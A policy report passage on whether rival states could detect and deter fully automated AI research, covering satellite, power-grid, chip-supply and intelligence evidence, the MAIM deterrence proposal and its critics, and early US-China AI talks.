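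An agreement could limit all experiments, so that verifiers would not need to determine whether a person or an AI planned each one. That would be easier to verify than a limit on automated research alone, but it would also restrict human researchers, including those who train models to study safety problems. To treat human and automated research differently, a verifier would need the developer's records of who submitted each job. Even those records may not be enough, since a researcher who approves an agent's script without reading it could be listed as its author.

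## What a rival state can see from outside, and whether a red line can rest on it

Without an agreement, a state can't attach sensors to a rival's chips, tap the rival's networks or re-run a sample of its work. It can use satellites, trade records, spies and information from the power grid to find most large data centres and estimate their size. Finding out whether a site runs research agents is much harder, and usually takes access to the developer's messages or staff.

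This is now a strategic problem because, under one well-known proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any rival that fully automates AI research. The threat can work only if a state can tell when its rival has started.

### Finding a data centre

From above, a data centre looks much like any other large building except for its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this clue weakens as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It might occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside such a small building stands out.

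A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units. A program that Clymer wrote to recognise data centres found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state actively hides its sites, they don't think anyone could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

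Infrared images can show whether a data centre is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that constant running and cooling may keep the building's temperature within a narrow range all day. They doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds.

Chip sales give a separate check on the total. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though the sites it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips. They expect investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues add that suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts could help reveal hidden sites, especially if inspectors can follow up on their leads.

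A million chips is far more than research agents need. At the rates estimated earlier for Anthropic's agents, 5,000 agents would need the equivalent of 200 to 8,400 H100s, which could fit in a site too small for satellites to find reliably. The experiments those agents plan might need many more chips. But a developer has little reason to hide the agents or the experiments, because it already has large, known sites where outsiders can't see what the chips are doing.

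### What the power grid shows

Large training runs can affect the power grid because the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together as they switch between calculating and exchanging gradients. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster may shed 80 to 95 per cent of its load in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds.

The public measurements are less clear-cut. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) recorded chip power during a real training run and found it steady except for sharp drops when the system saved a copy of the weights. The apparent strength of the swings may therefore depend on the size of the run and how often power is measured. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second,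 but notes that measurements from the next generation of sites were not yet public.

Unlike training, inference has no gradient exchange to synchronise a whole cluster. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronised servers, which would produce smaller swings in power draw. Over hours, however, training is the steadier load. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that draw close to full power for days or months, while inference load rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity.

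| Workload | Second by second | Hour by hour |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised training | Large, repeated swings | Nearly flat |
| Serving customers | Smaller swings | Follows users' days and weeks |
| Research agents | Smaller swings | Nearly flat if they work around the clock |

Research agents have the pattern in the last row because they are inference that doesn't have to wait for customers. That pattern doesn't prove a site is running research agents, even though no other workload in the table combines small swings with a flat daily load. Suppose a site's customers use 60 MW at night and 100 MW at midday. If the developer fills the spare capacity with research agents, the site draws a steady 100 MW. It would draw the same if customers left large batches of documents to process overnight.

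Even spotting the training is difficult from grid data. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, simulated three data centres of 200 to 250 MW that share one training job. Their method uses the readings that grid operators already collect every second and calculates how much of the variation at the sites follows a single common pattern. If there are N equally variable sites and each pair has a correlation of ρ, this share is

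SI = [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

For three sites, the index runs from 0.33 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are perfectly synchronized. In the simulation, a shared cooling cycle had already raised the usual level to 0.52.

The method flagged 52 per cent of the time windows in which the sites were in step, and 20.8 per cent of the others. The sites were out of step in most windows, so only about 28 per cent of the flags were correct. The method caught five of the 13 synchronised episodes. No site in the simulation ran inference, so the test doesn't show whether the method could tell training from inference. A foreign state would first have to steal the readings, and the developer could smooth its power use just to protect the grid, with equipment like that proposed in *EasyRider*.

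### Intercepted messages

Intercepted communications are the outside evidence most likely to reveal what a site is for. Encryption protects most of the traffic between data centres, so spies may learn more by targeting the developer's staff. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a state needs only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies.

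Such access could be very informative. Anthropic's rating of how much research Claude leads drew partly on Slack messages, and a spy who had those messages could attempt the same rating. That rating would be at least as rough as Anthropic's own. It would also depend on continued access, which the developer could cut off by fixing the security flaw or moving sensitive discussions elsewhere.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

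*Superintelligence Strategy* builds a theory of deterrence on this kind of surveillance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate every other state. If that state lost control of the AI, the AI could destroy the others. Because either outcome threatens rivals' survival, they expect rivals to sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it gets that far.

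They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. It works differently, however. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. The paper sets out a ladder of possible actions:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Secretly steal weights, degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
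3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants by computer.
4. Bomb them.
5. Attack many data centres or threaten other assets.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default state of affairs between major powers, since frontier projects are large and easy to sabotage. They also propose ways to make it more stable, such as states telling each other which projects would provoke them, building data centres away from cities and accepting inspections.

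A red line is an act that a state says will trigger a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes an example that Hendrycks gave after the paper came out: "A fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He expected this to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents already exceed the number in this example, but the company says it hasn't fully automated any area of research that it measured. The red line therefore depends on how much people still direct the work, which satellites can't observe.

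### Whether anyone can monitor the line

According to MIRI, deterrence requires that a rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and that the deterring state can monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI argues that MAIM has trouble meeting each of these conditions, partly because progress towards automated research is gradual. A rival can use what strategists call "salami slicing", advancing in small steps that each seem too minor to justify an attack.

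Later figures support this part of MIRI's objection. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose to 26 per cent within six months, with no obvious moment when a rival should have acted. MIRI also worries that the final stage could pass too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. A red line at the use of fully automated researchers would leave almost no margin, because the same models do ordinary software work.

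Drawing the red line earlier, at the development of capable models, would not solve this. A model trained to program well will probably also be better at AI research, and developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. They can also improve a model after training, for instance with a better harness.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres may be poor measures of progress, since a new algorithm can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts and across many laboratories, which would strain any intelligence service. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because the access a state needs to monitor a rival's research would also help it copy that research. A state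 that expects spies may plant false information to seem less advanced than it is.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable and which the victim can see coming. They add that governments currently regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections fully automated research takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They argue that deterrence would at least encourage states to communicate and accept inspections, and that the inspections could support earlier red lines.

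They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

A red line with a vague threshold can still deter when everyone can see the act it forbids, but it deters much less when the act is hidden. If someone took down the grid, the whole country would know within minutes, even if nobody had agreed beforehand how much damage was too much. But a company could fully automate its research without anything changing outside its buildings.

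The timing argument also works only if the evidence visible from outside becomes clearer over those months. If it doesn't, waiting only uses up the time available for a response. The reply is strongest if inspections come first, but MIRI sees a circularity, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain the inspections they need to know when to carry out that threat.

### Attacking the wrong site or missing the right one

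A state that relies on this evidence can mistakenly attack a site that only serves customers, or leave alone a site that does the forbidden research. Arnold gives an example in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence. In the opposite case, American intelligence overlooks a powerful new model design and fails to respond.

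How much evidence a state needs before attacking depends on how it compares these mistakes. Suppose it considers missing the research ten times as harmful as attacking an innocent site. If p is the probability that a site does the research, an attack seems worthwhile whenever

10p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A state acting at that threshold would hit an innocent site ten times out of eleven. If it considered a miss 100 times as harmful, it would attack at a probability of only 1 per cent. Arnold fears this kind of reasoning because each side may also expect the other to follow it, and so decide to attack first.

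Outside evidence may hardly change p, for the same reason that chip readings don't. If two governments saw the same pictures and power readings, one that started with p at 12 per cent would still attack, while one that started at 7 per cent would not.

The possibility of retaliation makes states more cautious. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A state that took this seriously might decide not to attack a rival's AI research even when it had good evidence.

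Both mistakes get worse when research and customer serving share a site. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 3,000 might run research agents. Destroying the site would stop the agents, but it would also destroy the 97,000 chips that hospitals, banks and other customers were using, so even a correct attack would do most of the harm of a mistaken one.

The developer could also restart the agents on 3,000 chips somewhere else. Suppose that this cuts the benefit of a correct attack to a tenth of what it was, so that the benefit equals the harm to customers. Since the attack now causes that harm whether or not the suspicion is right, it is worthwhile only if

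p > 1,

which is impossible. A state that weighed costs this way would leave the agents alone even if it were certain they were there. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects more than stop them, which makes this more than a theoretical worry.

A developer that feared sabotage would thus have a reason to mix research with customer serving. Separating them might protect its customers but would make its research an easier target. Commercial factors may also affect the choice. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) considers whether inference could move to many small sites near its users or stay on the large training campuses because the data is there. If it stayed, far more customer serving would run in the same buildings as research.

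To reduce the risk of attacking sites that merely serve consumers, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could read code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the site is creating new destabilising models. This check wouldn't be enough for a site where research agents use an existing model to plan experiments that run elsewhere. The inspector would have to judge what the agents' work was for, which would be difficult.

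### Earlier red lines and better intelligence

MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. These are physical activities, so a rival has a better chance of seeing them. MIRI accepts that this would forestall advanced AI and so delay some of its benefits. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies improve their monitoring of foreign computing whether or not there is an agreement.

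| Approach | What a rival could observe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Red line at fully automated research | Very little without spies or inspections | Mistaken attacks and missed research |
| Red line at large concentrations of compute | Construction, cooling and power use | Restricts customer serving along with research |
| Red line at advanced chip production | A few known factories and suppliers | Fewer chips for every purpose |
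| Better unilateral monitoring | Location and size of sites, and sometimes their use | Spying that may itself cause a crisis |

A limit on concentration would have to be quite low to stop research agents. If it were 10,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest size that satellites find reliably, a single site under the limit could still run between 6,000 and 240,000 agents at the rates estimated earlier. The limit would mainly hinder the training of better models and the largest experiments. It would also apply to existing sites. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic was already 47 times the limit at the end of 2025, so governments would have to break up or closely inspect sites that millions of customers use.

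Chip production is easier to watch. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced printing machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-speed memory AI chips need. They think building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now, and that in the worst case governments could halt production altogether.

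But a halt would leave the 20.2 million existing chips running, including those that research agents already use. Agents could also use any new inference-only chips that the red line allowed. A halt would also deny new chips to hospitals and software firms that have nothing to do with frontier research.

IFP recommends using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply records to learn where rivals have large amounts of compute and how they use it. It compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. IFP also expects governments to rely heavily on intelligence agencies if they have to make a deal before better verification technology is ready.

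Monitoring from outside places no burden on customers and doesn't commit anyone to an attack. It is most useful for finding unreported sites, the task for which satellites and supply records work best. Detecting research agents at a known site depends mainly on intercepted messages and human sources, which can stop providing information or mislead. A government may also be unable to show its evidence to allies or the public without revealing how it got it.

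### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold a dialogue, with a meeting due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's description of it. Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI, but both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

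Before the November talks in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their purpose was to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in a written statement.

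None of these commitments limits automated AI research or defines when it would become a threat. IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Until then, a government worried about a particular site could at least ask about it through the incident channel. The other side could truthfully answer that the site serves customers, even if research agents were also running there.
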